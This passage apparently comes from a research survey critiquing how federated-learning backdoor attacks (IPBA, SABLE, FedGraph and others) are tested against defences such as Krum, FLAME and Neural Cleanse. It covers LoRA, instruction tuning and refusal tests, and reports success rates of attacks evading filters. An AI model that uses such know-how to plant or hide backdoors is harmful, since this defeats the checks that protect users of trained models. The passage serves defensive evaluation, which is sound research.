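One reason is that clients in instruction tuning seldom train the whole model. With LoRA, a common method, they leave the original weights fixed and train two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is the change to a larger matrix. In *FedGraph*, clients train about 17 million numbers for a model of 6.7 billion weights. Different factors can have the same product. If one client sends $B=2$ and $A=3$ and another sends $B=3$ and $A=2$, both change the weight by 6, but a filter that compares the factors treats the updates as different. Averaging the factors also gives a change of $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$ instead of 6. All clients start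 a round with the same factors, which limits the problem, but the distance between LoRA updates is still not the same as the distance between the models they produce.

Prompt tuning reduces the update further. The model stays fixed, and clients train only a short list of numbers that the model receives with each input. If the model classifies images, the target label and the ASR keep their usual meaning. A defence's settings may no longer fit, however. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a typical length of 10 across a million weights, but only 1 across 10,000. A researcher who copies the noise level from an experiment on a full network may add far too little noise, or far too much relative to the size of the updates.

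Comparison with the classic defences isn't meaningful in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different information about the same people. A bank might know customers' incomes and a shop their purchases. Each runs its own part of a network and sends the output to a party that combines the outputs and usually holds the labels. The bank's and the shop's weights have different meanings and may differ in number, so Krum can't meaningfully compare them and the median can't meaningfully combine them. With two parties there is also no majority. A malicious party that has no labels can't relabel its examples either. Researchers would learn little by testing such an attack against the classic defences, even if they modified the code to run in this setting.

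FLTrust, FoolsGold and DeepSight apply only partly to encoders. FLTrust's clean examples can be unlabelled pictures, but an encoder lacks the final layer with separate weights for each class that DeepSight depends on and that FoolsGold used for deep networks.

Defences that inspect finished models also depend on labels. Neural Cleanse needs class labels, so it can't examine an encoder directly. Wang and colleagues instead applied it to the classifiers trained on the encoder. For IPBA, it flagged none of them, with anomaly scores between 0.98 and 1.37, below the threshold of 2. This tests a defender with access to those classifiers, which the server that ran the federated training may never see. Activation clustering, which looks for two separate groups of examples within a class, also needs labels, and *IPBA* assumes that they are available.

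### How much a defeated defence proves

Defeating a defence is weak evidence in favour of a new attack if a simpler attack already defeats that defence. In the benchmark of Dao and colleagues, for example, a fixed patch defeated both the trimmed mean and FLAME. The hair-colour results of Herath and colleagues with a second network, VGG-16, show why the simpler attack's results need to appear in the same table as the new attack's.

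| Defence | Ordinary poisoning | SABLE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 84.7% | 83.6% | −1.1 points |
| Multi-Krum | 79.1% | 94.5% | +15.4 points |
| FLAME | 70.3% | 80.2% | +9.9 points |
| FilterFL | 57.6% | 78.1% | +20.5 points |

SABLE had a success rate of 83.6% against the trimmed mean, but ordinary poisoning with the same sunglasses did slightly better. SABLE did better in the other three rows, though the FLAME result is uncertain because ordinary poisoning had a standard deviation of 15 points there.

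The defence tables in *IPBA*, *HPE* and *ADCA* contain no older attack, so a reader can't tell how much of each result is due to the new method, or even whether the defences were working. A 95% success rate could mean that the attack evades the filter or that the filter has a programming error.

Poor settings can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues chose FedGraph's similarity threshold after extensive experiments, so if FLAME ran with its default settings, part of the difference between the two defences may come from tuning. Their results with the Qwen model should also be repeated, because separate training runs rarely differ as evenly as those with FLAME and FedAvg do. In the refusal tests, the attack success rate is 1.4 to 1.6 points lower with FLAME than with FedAvg for all five attacks, although the rates themselves range from 34% to 85%.

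The share of malicious clients differs just as much. One of five clients was malicious in *IPBA* and *HPE*, two of eight in the experiments of Herath and colleagues, and up to four of ten in *FedGraph*. All are far above the shares that Nguyen and colleagues consider realistic. Results also depend on how often the malicious clients attack. When IPBA's malicious client attacked in only one round out of 16, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 77.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 80.5% on STL-10. ADCA had five malicious clients among 25, with ten clients selected at random in each round, so we can't tell which attack is stronger by comparing its 93% against FLAME with IPBA's 94%.

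The classic defences are still worth keeping in these tests. A new attack that fails against Krum has a serious weakness that readers should know about. A new defence has little to recommend it if it does no better than Krum when a minority of clients is poisoned, at least in that setting. Shared baselines also make errors easier to find. If FLAME gives very different results in two papers, readers can notice and look for the cause, which they couldn't do if each paper used only its own defences.

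### What a fair comparison needs

Most of the requirements follow from problems in the experiments above, and they cost more computing time than ingenuity.

- **The same trigger on a clean model,** as in *IPBA*. For goals without a fixed answer, the poisoned model also needs a test without the trigger.
- **An older attack under the same defences.** It should include at least one attack that each defence is known to stop, to show that the code works. Where the new attack uses several clients, the same number of clients should also carry out the simple version.
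- **Equal budgets.** The attacks need the same number of malicious clients, selection schedule, share of poisoned examples and number of rounds, followed by a period of honest training.
- **Equal tuning.** The researchers should spend as much effort on the old defences' settings as on their own method's, without using information that a real server would lack.
- **Tests on both sides of a defence's limits.** A failure of Krum with 20% malicious clients says something about the attack. A failure with every client poisoned says something about Krum's assumptions.
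- **A defence made for the setting.** For encoders this could be EmInspector, and for poisoned instruction data a method that inspects examples.
- **The cost to ordinary users.** Main accuracy should come from a model trained with the defence from the start.
- **Several random seeds,** with the spread of the results and not only the average.

Much of this would be easy to do for IPBA. Wang and colleagues had already tested BADFSS, an earlier attack on self-supervised training, without a defence. Its success rate was 66.4% on the task where IPBA reached 96.1%. Testing BADFSS against the same six defences would show whether Krum and FLAME can stop any backdoor at all in an encoder.
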